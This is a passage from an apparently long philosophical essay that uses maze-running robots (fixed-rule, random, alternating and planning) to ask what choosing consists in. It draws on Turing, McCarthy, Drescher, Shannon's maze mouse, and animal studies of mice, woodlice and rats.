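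A defender could reply that choosing may depend partly on things outside the chooser, as winning a race depends on the other runners. The word can be used that way, but then "the robot chose at A" means that A is a fork and that the robot was not under remote control, and it gives very little information about how the robot came to turn right.

If the fixed-rule robot was not already choosing, adding a counter does not make it choose when the result goes only to a display on its back. On its usual run, the display shows 2 at A, 2 at B, 0 at D2 and 2 at B again, and the robot makes the same turns as before. By McCarthy and Hayes's test, the count causes none of these turns, since the robot would have gone the same way if the display had read 7. The count is also not part of the robot's internal state, because it cannot affect the next move.

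So the count must affect what the robot does. noAxioms's argument about the Roomba relied on this. The Roomba has to register that a neglected path is there, or it will keep cleaning the same patch of floor. McCarthy gives a more sophisticated example from chess. Players call a position cramped when it leaves few moves that are not disastrous, and they try to cramp their opponents. To do that, they have to consider the available moves as a set, not just one at a time. McCarthy suggests that a robot could likewise conclude that it has too few possibilities and arrange to have more in future.

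A very simple robot can also meet the requirement. Suppose a robot counts the exits and takes the middle one, or the more leftward of the middle two if the number is even. At a crossroads with exits to the left, straight ahead and to the right, it goes straight ahead. If someone bricks up the right exit, which it was not going to take, it turns left. Its program responds to options it does not take, which the fixed-rule robot's program never does. For the same reason, its choices do not fit any ranking of directions. In a rationalizable choice function, removing an item that the chooser would not have taken never changes the result. The fixed-rule robot passes that test because its program stops checking at the first open way. The planning robot passes because removing a route that has already lost the comparison does not change which route wins.

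Robots that register their options and respond to them really do differ from robots that don't, and the thin view leaves this difference out. Still, it is hard to believe that counting to three makes the middle-exit robot a chooser. It will drive into a dead end as readily as towards the exit, because nothing in its program concerns where a corridor leads. McCarthy returned to the subject in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), which describes a chooser as taking the action with the apparently most preferred consequences.

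## Does a coin toss make it a choice?

The random robot considers the consequences of a turn no more than the fixed-rule robot does, but unlike the other four robots, it could turn differently in exactly the same circumstances. When the fixed-rule robot comes up from S to A, its rule and sensor readings send it right, and they would do so again if everything were put back exactly as it was. The random robot might go left instead, so it could enter D1 without the intervention McCarthy and Hayes imagined, in which someone disconnects the robot's program from its motors.

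Libertarians about free will, who need not be political libertarians, hold that people sometimes choose freely and that they could not do so if determinism were true. On the usual version of this view, someone who chose freely could have done something else even with the same past and the same laws of nature. At junction A, the random robot has more than one possible future, while the fixed-rule robot has only one. If a choice only requires more than one possible future, the random robot is the only robot in the series that chooses.

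A coin toss could make the robot's move a choice only if the result were undetermined. How an ordinary coin lands may depend entirely on how it is tossed, and most programs that produce random numbers calculate them from a starting number, so the same start always gives the same series. A small radioactive source is more promising, because on the standard reading of quantum physics nothing fixes in advance when an atom will decay. Suppose the random robot carries such a source and its tosses really are undetermined.

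### Roulette wheels and radium

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, described a digital computer "with a random element", whose instructions can include throwing a die and storing the result. He wrote that people sometimes said such a machine had free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself".

Turing returned to the subject in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). He believed that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain, but he saw a difficulty, because behaving like a brain seems to involve free will and a program completely determines what the computer does. He thought that our feeling of free will might be an illusion, or that we might really have free will but show no sign of it in our behaviour. In the second case, even a perfect imitation by a machine would be a sham. Turing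 did not know how anyone could decide between these possibilities, but in either case a machine that imitates a brain has to appear to have free will. He suggested that a designer could achieve this by making the machine's behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or some radium.

He then said that even this was unnecessary, because it is not difficult to design a machine that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. He added that a random element, however the designer produces it, does not solve the main problem of how to programme a machine to think.

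So Turing offered chance as a way to make a machine appear free. Philosophers disagree about whether he thought appearing free was enough to be free. Diane Proudfoot quotes Jack Copeland's reading, on which a deterministic machine gives only a convincing imitation of something with free will. She argues instead that, for Turing, being free consists in appearing free to suitable observers, much as being red consists in looking red to normal observers. She cites his remark that if a machine did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say it "had originated something". The radium does not make the machine free on either reading.

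### Two bales and two candles

Chance seems to matter more in an old puzzle known as Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. A hungry ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay. Both attract it equally, so it stays where it is and starves. A person in the same position would presumably just pick a bale, which might suggest that the person has a power of choice that the ass lacks.

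The planning robot can face the same problem. If a builder opens a second exit at D2, the robot's map shows two routes out, each three corridors long. If its program let it set off only when one route was shorter than every other, the robot would never leave S. A coin toss would get it moving, but so does its existing rule, which is to take the route that bears left first.

William Grey Walter, a neurologist in Bristol, built a robot that avoids the dilemma in another way. According to the introduction to Walter's *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953), he made the first two of his light-seeking "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, around 1948. Each had a single light-sensitive cell that turned with the front wheel. When the cell detected a light, the cell and wheel stopped turning and the tortoise drove quickly forward.

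Walter released one of these machines at about equal distances from two candles. He explained what happened in his remarks on the design, which are collected on the web page *M. speculatrix*. Even if the candles are perfectly symmetrical in space, he said, they are not symmetrical in time, because a rotating cell has to face one of them first. On this run the cell happened to face the left candle first, so the tortoise went there. Close to the flame, a separate response to bright light took over and the tortoise wandered across to the other candle, where the same thing happened, so its path made a figure of eight. Walter compared it with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's robot "moth", which had no scanner and, he said, would trundle midway between two targets and miss both.

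Walter described the dilemma as that of a creature without free will, and Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* reports that in 1950 he suggested his tortoises had free will. The run with the candles is poor evidence for that, because which candle the tortoise visits first depends on where its cell is pointing when somebody puts it down and on which way the cell turns. The tortoise could already get away from the candles with the cell's regular rotation. In a 1960 letter, Walter considered replacing that rotation with purely random scanning because it might look more like the movement of real animals.

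The ass, then, lacks a way of breaking ties, and a left-first rule or a rotating eye breaks them as well as a coin does. The random robot's coin isn't even a tie-breaker, because at B, where one corridor leads out and the other is a dead end, the robot tosses just as it would if both led out.

### Variation without control

If we reran the random robot's arrival at A a thousand times from exactly the same state, it would enter D1 on about 500 runs and go on to B on the rest. The robot is the same in every run until the toss, so nothing about it explains why it enters D1 on one run and goes on to B on another. Critics of libertarianism conclude that chance makes an agent's behavior vary without giving the agent any control over it.

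Proudfoot applies the objection to Turing's roulette wheel. Accounts of free will usually require that the agent could have acted differently, or that the action ultimately originated with the agent. A machine with a wheel inside it meets these conditions only because the wheel determines its actions and could have stopped somewhere else. The machine could not voluntarily have acted otherwise. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, likewise holds that the pure chance in quantum mechanics "adds only randomness" to decision making. Proudfoot also quotes the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who argued in the 1920s that quantum physics had removed the scientific objection to free will, but who remarked that it seemed contrary to the dignity of the mind to put it at the mercy of uncaused impulses.

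On the thin view of choice, a robot chooses if its own workings produce the turn. The random robot meets this condition because its coin is inside it. If a bystander at A instead tossed a coin to decide which of two gates to open, and the robot went east, we would say that the bystander or the coin had sent it there. But having the coin inside gives the robot no more influence over the toss, because the result doesn't depend on anything the robot has sensed, stored or calculated.

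A robot could have some influence over the odds. Suppose the backtracking robot used a loaded coin that sent it into an untried corridor nine times out of ten and into a marked one otherwise. Its record of the maze would then affect where it went by biasing the coin, while the remaining chance would only send it back into a marked corridor one time in ten. If the builder increased the record's influence until it settled every turn, no chance would be left.

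### The same run from a list

Replacing the coin with a tape of random digits shows how little the openness contributes. In a passage from around 1951 that Proudfoot quotes, Turing proposed giving each learning machine a tape with a random series of 0s and 1s, in equal quantities, to use in its choices. If 0 stands for the more leftward way in the small maze and 1 for the more rightward, the random robot's four tosses on the seven-corridor run S-A-D1-A-S-A-B-E are 0, 1, 1, 0.

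Suppose a second robot carries these digits on a tape and reads the next one at each fork instead of tossing a coin. It would drive the same seven corridors, but its program is deterministic, because the same place on the tape always produces the same turn. If we reran its first arrival at A a thousand times, it would enter D1 every time.

The robot doesn't need a tape if it can calculate the digits. Turing's example was π. Suppose an odd digit sends the robot right and an even one sends it left. The digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 and 2 take it along S-A-B-D2-B-A-D1-A-S-A-B-E, which is eleven corridors. The run looks as aimless as the random robot's runs, but it is the same every time the robot starts from the 3.

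Other lists reproduce the behavior of robots already in the series. In the small maze, a tape of 1s produces the fixed-rule robot's run and a tape of 0s produces the 3pi's. A tape that reads 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on makes the robot go back and forth between D1 and S forever, as the alternating robot does when it turns left first. So, unlike the random robot, a robot that reads an arbitrary tape isn't guaranteed to escape eventually. But if somebody fills a long tape with coin tosses beforehand, every route that fits on it is as likely as it would be if the robot tossed a coin at each fork.

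Both programs take a digit and turn accordingly, and whether the digit was fixed a moment before or a night before makes no difference to what either robot registers or works out. However, at the moment of arrival, only the first robot could have gone either way with everything else unchanged. If choosing requires that, only the first robot chose. But it is hard to believe that the history of one digit could make one robot a chooser and the other a machine that merely reads a list.

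### Openness plus control

Libertarians can agree with all this, because they need not say that openness is enough. By the philosopher Mark Balaguer's definition, a person has libertarian freedom if at least some of their decisions are both undetermined and appropriately non-random, and the indeterminacy helps bring about the non-randomness. A decision that merely happened to have both features would not qualify.

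The random robot meets the first condition if its source works as supposed, but it fails the second, so it is not a counterexample to libertarianism. The stored digits don't refute the view either. A car with no engine won't start with or without its key, but that doesn't show that keys are useless. Openness might likewise contribute nothing to a robot without control and still be essential to an agent with control.

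The difficulty lies in the last condition. In the earlier maze with exits at both E and D2, the planning robot could break the tie with a coin toss. Whichever exit it takes, its program has found that the route gets it out in three corridors and that no route is shorter. It never enters D1. Its move is then undetermined but also rests on a comparison, which looks much more like what a libertarian wants. But the comparison that keeps the robot out of D1 is deterministic. If we replaced the toss with a stored digit, the robot would still take one of the two best routes. The toss adds variety only among the routes that the rest of the program allows.

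A libertarian will answer that a person is not built like this. On this view, when someone torn between two careers decides, the person settles the matter, not some component inside them. If that is right, the indeterminacy in a human decision could do something that a radioactive source in a robot cannot. Critics ask what the person's settling it consists in, beyond one undetermined event happening rather than another. The robots can't resolve this dispute, because the undetermined event in a robot always happens in a part that an engineer could unplug. Balaguer argues only that we have no good reason to believe in determinism, even in weak forms, and so determinism gives us no good reason to doubt that we are free in his sense. The maze provides no evidence against that argument, or for the view that the random robot chooses.

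### Tossing a coin for a reason

Tossing a coin is sometimes sensible. Suppose a runner has to get past A every morning while a catcher, who has watched all the earlier runs, waits in the western or the eastern corridor. A runner who always turns right will soon meet the catcher every day, and so will one who alternates, once the catcher notices the pattern.

If the runner goes west with probability p and the catcher waits there with probability q, the chance of a meeting is:

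```
pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)
```

When p is one half, the catcher's chance of success is one half whatever the catcher does. When p is 0.7, a catcher who knows it can wait in the west every day and succeed 70 per cent of the time. Against an opponent who has learned the runner's habits, the runner can do no better than even odds.

A runner who works this out and takes a coin to the fork has chosen to let the coin settle the direction. Their reason for tossing explains when they toss and when they stop, though it doesn't favor west over east. If the catcher goes home, the runner can put the coin away, and if the western corridor floods, they can ignore the coin when it comes up west. The random robot would do just as well against the catcher, because its odds are also even. But its program contains nothing about catchers and it would go on tossing in an empty maze, so if anyone had a reason for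 its tosses, it was the builder.

The stored list also has a disadvantage in this game. A catcher who gets a copy of the runner's tape of random digits can predict every move the runner makes from it, whereas nobody can copy coin tosses that haven't happened yet. As long as the tape stays secret, though, it serves the runner as well as an undetermined toss.

Animals also become less predictable when doing so earns them more reward. Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020), in *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, tested this with 27 mice in a round arena one metre across. Mice were rewarded at three spots on the floor with a brief electrical stimulation of a pathway in the brain. A mouse could not earn two rewards in a row at the same spot, so its next reward had to come from one of the other two. During training, every move to a different spot was rewarded,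 and the mice settled into circling the three spots, with an occasional U-turn.

The experimenters then changed the rule. At each step, a computer added each of the two possible next choices to the mouse's last nine and calculated how complex the two resulting sequences were, using a measure that is low when a sequence consists of repeated patterns. The mouse was rewarded only for the choice that produced the more complex sequence, or for either choice if the sequences were equally complex. The rule involved no chance. A mouse that kept circling would get nothing, and one that memorized a suitable sequence could earn a reward every time. Both choices are rewarded in half of the possible cases and only one is rewarded in the other half, so choosing at random succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

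Over ten sessions the mice's success rate rose and then levelled off close to 75 per cent. In the last session, 65.5 per cent of their sequences did not differ significantly from randomly generated ones. The mice made U-turns about 30 per cent of the time, whereas a fair coin would produce them half the time, and each turn depended somewhat on the one before. But Belkaid and colleagues found no sign that the mice had memorised rewarded sequences, or that missing a reward made them change direction at the next step.

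Losing a quarter of the rewards was not enough to make the mice vary their routes. The experimenters tested this by moving a second group straight from training to a condition in which every spot gave a reward at random, 75 per cent of the time. Those mice mostly went on circling.

A learning model helped to explain the difference. It gives each action a value and selects it with a probability proportional to e^(value/τ), where τ, the temperature, controls how much the values matter. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the model takes the better one about 99 per cent of the time when τ is 0.2 and about 52 per cent when τ is 10. The version that best fitted the mice had a small memory, and its randomness increased over the sessions.

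This puts the mice somewhere between the random robot and the runner. Unlike the robot, whose odds never change, the mice behaved more randomly when randomness brought more rewards. But when the experimenters switched these mice to the condition with random rewards, they kept varying their routes, although circling would now have earned as many rewards with fewer U-turns. A runner who understood the game would have stopped varying the route. Belkaid and colleagues also caution that the mice need not have been aware of the possible strategies. The experiment also doesn't show that anything in a mouse's brain is undetermined, because a deterministic process, like the one that generates the digits of π, could produce this much variation.

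### Why chance looks like freedom

People may be inclined to credit the random robot with choice because its behaviour is random. Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, proposed that people attribute randomness in behaviour to free will, and tested this in two experiments. In the first, participants prompted to perform a random sequence of actions experienced their behaviour as more freely chosen than those prompted to perform a deterministic one. In the second, participants rated an animated agent's behaviour as more freely chosen when its sequence was random, even when the randomness came largely from the agent's surroundings.

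These results suggest that people treat variation as a sign of freedom, both in themselves and in others. That would help explain why some of Turing's contemporaries said that a computer with a die had free will. But the experiments measured only how free the behaviour felt or looked. In the first one, both groups did what the experimenters prompted them to do, and the group that felt freer wasn't necessarily freer. People making such judgments also can't detect openness. Someone who watched the random robot drive its seven corridors and then watched the tape robot do the same would see two identical runs and have no grounds for rating them differently.

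The data don't fully support the word "mistaking" in the title. Ratings can show that people associate randomness with free will, but calling this a mistake assumes that randomness is not free will. The random robot is a good reason to think that it isn't. A libertarian could still say that the association is sometimes reliable, because people whose choices were undetermined would also tend to vary in what they did.

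## What does remembering the last turn add?

The random robot tosses at every fork, regardless of its previous turn. The alternating robot is the simplest in the series whose own past affects its next move. Two robots running this program could reach A together, facing the same way, and leave by different corridors because one had last turned left and the other right.

### A machine with two states

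The whole memory is one bit, a piece of information with two possible values:

```
              at a fork, go right
             -------------------->
 last: LEFT                         last: RIGHT
             <--------------------
              at a fork, go left
```

Bends and dead ends do not change the state. A robot that starts in "last: LEFT" goes right at its first fork even though it has never turned left.

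In the small maze, the robot's next move depends on which fork it has reached, which corridor it came by and the value of the bit. There are five ways of arriving at a fork, which makes ten situations in all, and each has exactly one outcome:

| Arrives at | If the next turn is left | If the next turn is right |
|---|---|---|
| A from S | D1, never gets out | B, then the exit |
| A from D1 | B, never gets out | S, never gets out |
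| A from B | S, later the exit | D1, never gets out |
| B from A | the exit | D2, never gets out |
| B from D2 | A, never gets out | the exit |

If a situation recurs, the same events must follow it again. This is why the robot that turns left first keeps going back and forth between D1 and S. The other four hopeless situations form a longer loop, D1-A-B-D2-B-A-D1. A robot in that loop reaches B twice each lap and passes the exit both times.

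The bit records the last turn but not where the robot made it. When the robot comes up from S for the thousandth time, its internal state is the same as it was the first time. A bit that recorded whether the robot had already been into D1 would be more useful, because the program could use it to send the robot on to B.

### Woodlice

Outside mazes, alternating left and right turns is a good way to keep going in roughly one direction. If someone walks 100 blocks through a city of square blocks, turning at every corner, alternating takes them about 71 blocks from the start, measured in a straight line. Turning left or right at random typically takes them about 10 blocks away, and always turning right brings them back to the start. Woodlice are small land crustaceans that live among stones, pebbles and plant stems. *Antipredatory strategies of terrestrial isopods* describes systematic alternation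 as their most effective way of holding a straight course.

Hughes (1989), in *Tactile Cues, Bilaterally Asymmetrical Leg Movements and Body Distortion*, sent 48 woodlice and 48 closely related pill bugs one at a time along a narrow runway with a single right-angled bend. The bend went left for half of each species and right for the other half. After the bend, the runway opened onto a flat surface where the animal could turn either way. There, 43 of the woodlice (90 per cent) and 39 of the pill bugs (81 per cent) turned in the opposite direction to the bend. If the bend had no effect, about half would have done so.

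Hughes's explanation is that a turn works the legs unevenly. In a right turn, the left legs are on the outside and travel further. Afterwards, the right legs, which have worked less, have more influence and turn the animal left, as a boat turns left when someone pulls harder on the oar on its right side.

A rival proposal was that woodlice respond to the bending of their body segments. Hughes tested this by lining the outer half of the floor at the bend with smooth glass for some of the woodlice. Their inner legs, on rougher paper, had to do more of the work than usual, but their bodies bent just as much. These woodlice later turned back by 17 degrees on average, compared with 48 degrees for those that had walked only on paper, which supports the explanation based on leg work. However, the share that alternated differed much less, at 11 of 16 on glass and 16 of 20 on paper. Hughes also excluded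 eight of the 24 glass-floor woodlice, because some did not keep one side on the glass and the other on the paper, and others turned round. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how sharply woodlice turn than about which way they go.

Hughes suggested that sense organs in the legs send signals about the turn to the nervous system, which then adjusts the next one. He thought the most mechanical explanation, that the outer legs are tired, was unlikely because the tendency to alternate fades as the walk to the next turn gets longer, and more walking would not rest tired legs. He also cited M. W. Schafer's finding that woodlice alternate even when someone moves them round the first turn and their own legs do not move. Something besides the legs must register the turn in those cases. Ono and Takagi (2006), in *Turn Alternation of the Pill Bug Armadillidium vulgare and Its Adaptive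 Significance*, compared pill bugs in zigzag and straight pathways and likewise suggested that their nervous systems contain an innate turning pattern.

Whatever carries the woodlouse's trace of its last turn, the trace fades with distance, while the robot's bit would survive a corridor of any length. The trace also varies in strength, since animals that had run into the wall at the bend and turned abruptly made sharper turns afterwards than animals that had rounded the bend gradually. According to *Biotremology in arthropods*, woodlice also alternate more when they are hungry, in dry or very bright places, or exposed to predators.

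Some researchers think that pill bugs do more than follow such a mechanism. Moriyama (1999), in *Decision-Making and Turn Alternation in Pill Bugs (Armadillidium Vulgare)*, mounted T-shaped junctions on turntables so that each pill bug met up to 100 in a row on each of two days. The air was dry, which makes pill bugs alternate more, but in this apparatus alternating only made them walk more and lose more water. Of the twelve animals whose results Moriyama analysed, three kept alternating at a high rate and four at a low rate. The other five alternated more and more often, then abruptly less.

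On the third day, after 50 more junctions, Moriyama made every turn lead into a blind alley. All five animals in the last group escaped by climbing a rough wooden wall. Only one of the other seven and two of 18 pill bugs that had not been through the earlier junctions did the same. Moriyama concluded that the five had stopped alternating by their own decision, not by random error.

The escapes are striking, but the groups were small and Moriyama sorted the animals after seeing how they had behaved. He also measured the rise in alternation up to the first session in which an animal alternated every time, and a series that stops at its highest possible value is likely to show a rise. Each value was based on only about five turns. Even if the pattern is real, it might have been caused by two days of walking rather than by the failure to reach damp ground. A comparison group that walked just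 as far but did reach damp ground would help to separate the two.

*Active Antennal Searching Suggesting Anticipatory Capability in Pill Bugs (Armadillidium Vulgare)* (Moriyama, Kojima and Sakuma, 2008) describes a later experiment with pill bugs on a ring surrounded by water, with small obstacles along it. The animals touched the obstacles repeatedly with their antennae and then climbed onto them. This is more flexible than alternating turns, but touching something before climbing it needn't involve anticipation. In *Decision-making in pill bugs*, Moriyama and Migita (2013) studied animals that start to turn the same way twice and then change direction, and asked whether this is a decision or a random error. It could also come from a fixed mechanism that detects a repeated turn and corrects it.

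### Rats

A rat exploring a T-maze, which has one fork and two arms, tends to choose the arm it did not take on its last visit, even without a reward. Psychologists call this spontaneous alternation. It looks like the woodlice's behavior, but the rat might be turning the opposite way from last time, heading in the opposite compass direction, or going to the place it did not just visit. All three rules lead to the same arm in a single T-maze.

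A cross-shaped maze can show whether a rat alternates turns or places. Suppose a rat starts at the south end and turns right, into the east arm, and the experimenter then starts it from the north end. A left turn now leads back to the east arm. A rat that alternates turns will therefore visit the same place twice, while one that alternates places will turn right again and go west. Rats can also follow landmarks and scent trails, so experimenters have to rule these out. *Dismantling the Papez circuit for memory in rats* describes doing so in stages, first by using a second maze and later by running the rats in the dark.

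In *Cues for Spontaneous Alternation* (1966), Douglas tested many possible cues, alone and in combination, and found that two tendencies accounted for all the alternation he observed. Rats weakly avoided their own scent trails and had a much stronger tendency to go in opposite directions at the fork. He suggested that the stronger tendency depends on a sense of direction or position in space. In *Spontaneous alternation and middle ear disease* (1966), he reported that rats with the disease avoided scent trails normally but stopped alternating when he removed the trails. He took this as evidence that the stronger tendency relies on the balance organs of the inner ear.

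Dudchenko and Davidson (2002), in *Rats use a sense of direction to alternate on T-mazes*, separated turns from compass directions by holding the second run in another maze in the next room. The rats had been trained, and the experimenters forced the first turn. For example, a rat might head north on the first run and be forced to turn west. If the second maze faced the same way, its east arm was both the opposite turn and the opposite direction. If the second maze was rotated 90 degrees, its arms pointed north and south, so the rat could still make the opposite turn, but neither arm lay opposite to west. The rats chose correctly when the mazes faced the same way, but fell to chance (50 per cent) when the second was rotated. If they had simply been alternating turns, the rotation would have made no difference.

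Rotating the maze made no difference in Potegal, Day and Abraham's *Maze orientation, visual and vestibular cues in two-maze spontaneous alternation of rats*, where rats alternated at the same above-chance rate whether the two mazes were parallel or perpendicular. Those rats alternated spontaneously, so training may explain the disagreement. Blinding the rats had no effect, but cutting the nerves from the balance organs on both sides severely reduced alternation for up to a year. The effect of the nerve damage fits either rule, since a rat could use the same signals to register a single turn or to track which way it is facing.

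Rats may also switch to another cue when an experimenter takes one away. In *How do animals actually solve the T maze?*, Dudchenko (2001) trained one group of rats with landmarks around the maze and another without. Both groups learned equally well, and the group without landmarks stayed above chance even when he disrupted cues outside the maze, cues inside it and cues from the rats' own motion.

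Longer patterns need more memory. *Rodent maze studies* reports that the psychologist W. S. Hunter's rats learned to go left, right, left, right in a T-shaped box, but none learned left, left, right, right. Remembering only the last turn isn't enough for the second pattern, because a left turn is sometimes followed by another left and sometimes by a right. A robot can produce this pattern by doing the opposite of the turn before last, which takes two bits of memory. With this rule, it gets out of the small maze from three of its four possible starting states. From the fourth, which begins with two right turns, it drives S-A-B-D2-B-A-S forever. The robot remembers its last two turns but still stores no information about places.

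A builder could make the alternating robot without a memory chip. Each turn would wind a spring that pushes the steering the other way at the next fork. The robot would make the same turns as before, and the wound spring would count as internal state. A left-right-left-right pattern can therefore come from a mechanical after-effect, a stored bit or a memory of places, and experimenters can tell these apart only by changing the conditions.

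### A switch that toggles

Some bedside lamps have a button that turns them on at one press and off at the next. Such a lamp has the same state diagram as the alternating robot, with presses in place of forks, "on" in place of left, and "off" in place of right. What each press does depends on what the last one did, so the lamp's behaviour depends on its own history, as the robot's does. If that were enough for choosing, the lamp would choose to come on, yet hardly anyone would say that it does.

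The best objection to comparing the alternating robot with a bicycle light is that the robot has to detect forks. Only a fork changes its bit, so unlike the fixed-rule robot, it has to register whether there is more than one way onward. A weaker objection is that the robot drives itself, whereas somebody has to press the light's button. A timer could press the button instead, as in a flashing bicycle light.

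Bricking up one corridor can decide whether the robot gets out. If the builder sets the first turn to the right, the robot normally goes right at A, left at B and out. It never enters the corridor to D1, but bricking up that corridor turns A into a bend. The robot then rounds A without changing the bit and turns right at B into D2. When it comes back to B it turns left, away from the exit, and after a trip to S it reaches B again with a right turn due, so it repeats this route and never gets out. If the first turn is set to the left, the robot is normally stuck, but bricking up the corridor lets it escape because it now makes its left turn at B.

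The alternating robot therefore responds to options it does not take, though the effect shows only at a later fork. A lamp could do the same if an electrician wired it so that a press toggled it only when two doors were open. Closing one door would then change what later presses did. This wiring would make the lamp harder to predict, but it would not make it any more of a chooser.

People sometimes choose based on what they did last. Someone who took the eastern path yesterday may take the western one today because they want a change. Their memory of yesterday affects what they want from the walk, and if the western path is flooded they can go east again. The alternating robot's program contains no wants for the bit to affect. The robot goes left because it last went right, even when that takes it back to D1.

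A choice also does not have to depend on the chooser's last move. A visitor who has just arrived in a town can choose between two roads, and the planning robot could compare the routes on its first run if someone had given it the map.

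## Is it the map that matters, or the comparison of outcomes?

The alternating robot stores one bit, while the automaton that Claude Shannon built for five-by-five mazes at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the early 1950s stored fifty. Its best-known version was a wooden mouse called Theseus. According to Time's *Mouse with a Memory* (1952), the mouse contained only a bar magnet, and its "brains" were telephone relays under the floor. A moving electromagnet pulled it through the maze.

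Theseus wandered until it found the goal, and after that it could drive straight there. The planning robot also sets off along a direct route, but the two machines get their routes in very different ways.

### Twenty-five arrows

Sugimoto (2010), in *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine*, sets out the rules from Shannon's own descriptions of an earlier version, in which a metal finger moved through the maze. The mouse version seems to have kept the main circuits. Each of the 25 squares had two relays, which stored the direction in which the machine had last left that square as one of the four compass directions. The machine had no other memory.

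When the exploring machine enters a square, it reads the arrow and first tries the direction a quarter turn anticlockwise from it. If it hits a partition, it returns to the middle of the square and tries the next direction anticlockwise. It goes back the way it came only if every other direction is blocked. For example, if it last left a square to the east and now enters from the south, it tries north, then west, then east. Shannon added the rule about going back during development, and without it the machine took about three times as long.

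The small maze would fit on Shannon's board. If every arrow starts out pointing north, the machine drives S-A-D1-A-S-A-B-D2-B-E, which is nine corridors. After visiting D1, it goes back to S before trying the corridor to B, which the backtracking robot would never do. This run shows that the machine's exploration is not equivalent to Trémaux's method, although *Shannon's Mouse*, a web simulation of the machine, says it is.

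Once the machine has reached the goal, it switches to a second rule, which is to follow the arrow in each square. In the small maze the arrows at S, A and B now point north, east and north, so the next run takes three corridors. If the partitions stay in place, the arrows cannot lead into a dead end or round in a circle, because each arrow records the machine's last departure from a square, and its last departure from the following square came later. The arrows therefore always lead towards the end of the exploratory run, where the goal was. Sugimoto writes that the arrows give the shortest way, but that is certain only in a maze without loops. In a ring of squares, the machine may have found the goal by going the long way round.

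If somebody moves a partition after the machine has learned a route, the old arrows may send it round a loop. To break the loop, Shannon added a counter, the "discouragement circuit", which returns the machine to exploring at the 24th step. A route through 25 squares that never repeats one has at most 24 steps, so a machine still travelling by then is almost certainly going in circles.

Shannon (1953), in *Computers and Automata*, credited the mouse with four abilities "at a very primitive level". It could solve a problem by trial and error, repeat the solution without the errors, add new information to a partial solution, and forget a solution that no longer applied. These are considerable achievements for about 110 relays, but none of them involves working out where a route would lead before taking it. While exploring, the machine goes straight from an arrow to a turn, and once trained,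 it does the same with a simpler rule. The counter also follows a rule of this kind, changing the machine's behaviour when it reaches a certain number. If Shannon had moved the goal to another square, the arrows would still have pointed to the old one.

### Results and preferences

McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* describes the step that Theseus leaves out. In McCarthy's theory, a system that chooses has two parts. One works out the possible actions and what each would lead to, and the other picks the action with the preferred result and carries it out. For a choice between two actions, he writes:

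```
Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s))
    then a1 else a2
```

Here s is the present situation, and a1 and a2 are the two actions. Result(a1, s) is the situation that would follow if the actor did a1 in s. Prefers is true if the actor prefers the first of the two resulting situations to the second. Choose gives a1 if Prefers is true and a2 otherwise. Under a further formula, the actor does whatever Choose gives, so an actor with no preference between the two situations does a2.

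In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" can do one thing that would leave him with two million dollars or another that would leave him with one million. John prefers any situation in which he has more money, so he does the first. Nothing in the example is random, and anyone who knows the formulas can deduce what John will do.

The planning robot has three routes on its map, so its program has to apply the formula twice, first to two routes and then to the better of those and the third. The program ranks reaching the exit above not reaching it, and a short route above a long one, so it selects S-A-B-E.

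McCarthy calls the theory that supplies the results non-deterministic, meaning that it specifies what would follow from each action but not which action will occur. A map has the same property, since it shows two corridors leading on from A but not which one the robot will take. The system as a whole can still be deterministic, because the preference determines which action occurs. According to McCarthy, we sense that several futures are open to us because we use a theory with branches to choose a single action.

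The results also need not be accurate or complete. For McCarthy, they are simplified situations that the agent uses to decide, and he thinks that finding the right kind of simplification is part of the problem of building human-level AI. The planning robot's map leaves out the colour of the walls and the state of the battery, and it could also be wrong. If somebody locked E overnight without updating the map, the robot would still drive to E in the morning. On McCarthy's account it would still have chosen, since it took the action its program ranked highest.

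### The reality of addition

The computer scientist Gary Drescher gives a very similar account in *Good and Real* (2006), which contrasts "situation-action" with "prediction-value" machinery. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who adopted Drescher's phrase "choice machines" for human beings, told *Reason* that a situation-action machine is like a person who carries a list of rules in a wallet and obeys it without knowing why. A choice machine, according to the longer quotation on ArtsJournal, anticipates the likely outcome of each action and chooses by how much it values that outcome.

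In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) asks us to imagine an agent in a computer simulation. If it moves right, it will get fruit, and if it moves left, it will fall off a cliff. The program and the starting conditions fix everything that happens in this world, but it still makes sense for the agent to work out what each move would lead to and select the one with the better result. Drescher says this is what choosing consists of, in the agent and in us.

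The agent never moves left because it worked out what would happen at the cliff if it did. The planning robot stays out of D1 in the same way. The fixed-rule robot also turns away from D1 when it first reaches A, but its program contains nothing about what would have happened if it had gone in.

Drescher rejects the objection that no choice takes place if the outcome was fixed all along, because we don't say this about other computations. A computer really adds a list of numbers even though the total is fixed before it starts. Clark's review, also titled *Good and Real*, quotes a parallel argument from Drescher's book that a motor really exerts force even if its every turn was determined in advance.

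The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that a determined process has no effect or isn't real. If the planning robot's program had not compared the routes, the robot would not have taken the route it did to E. Drescher adds that agents who compare outcomes will do better than agents who move at random or who see no point in acting because the future is fixed.

This reply is less effective against libertarians, who think that a free choice, unlike addition, requires more than one possible future. They can agree that the comparison really took place and deny that it was a free choice. The analogy with addition works only if choosing is a computation, which is the point in dispute. The reply would also show that the fixed-rule robot really follows its rule, which nobody doubted, so it doesn't distinguish the two robots. Drescher's definition does, but that definition needs its own support.

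Part of that support comes from a problem with the alternative, since the random robot's open future gave it no control over its turns. Comparing outcomes gives the planning robot some control, at least in the sense that where it ends up depends on what its program has calculated about each route.

Drescher also argues that people sometimes have a choice about things their actions do not cause. He admits he has no formal theory of what "would be the case if" means in such situations. The maze does not test that part of his view, because the planning robot can get to a place only by driving there.

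### Moving the exit

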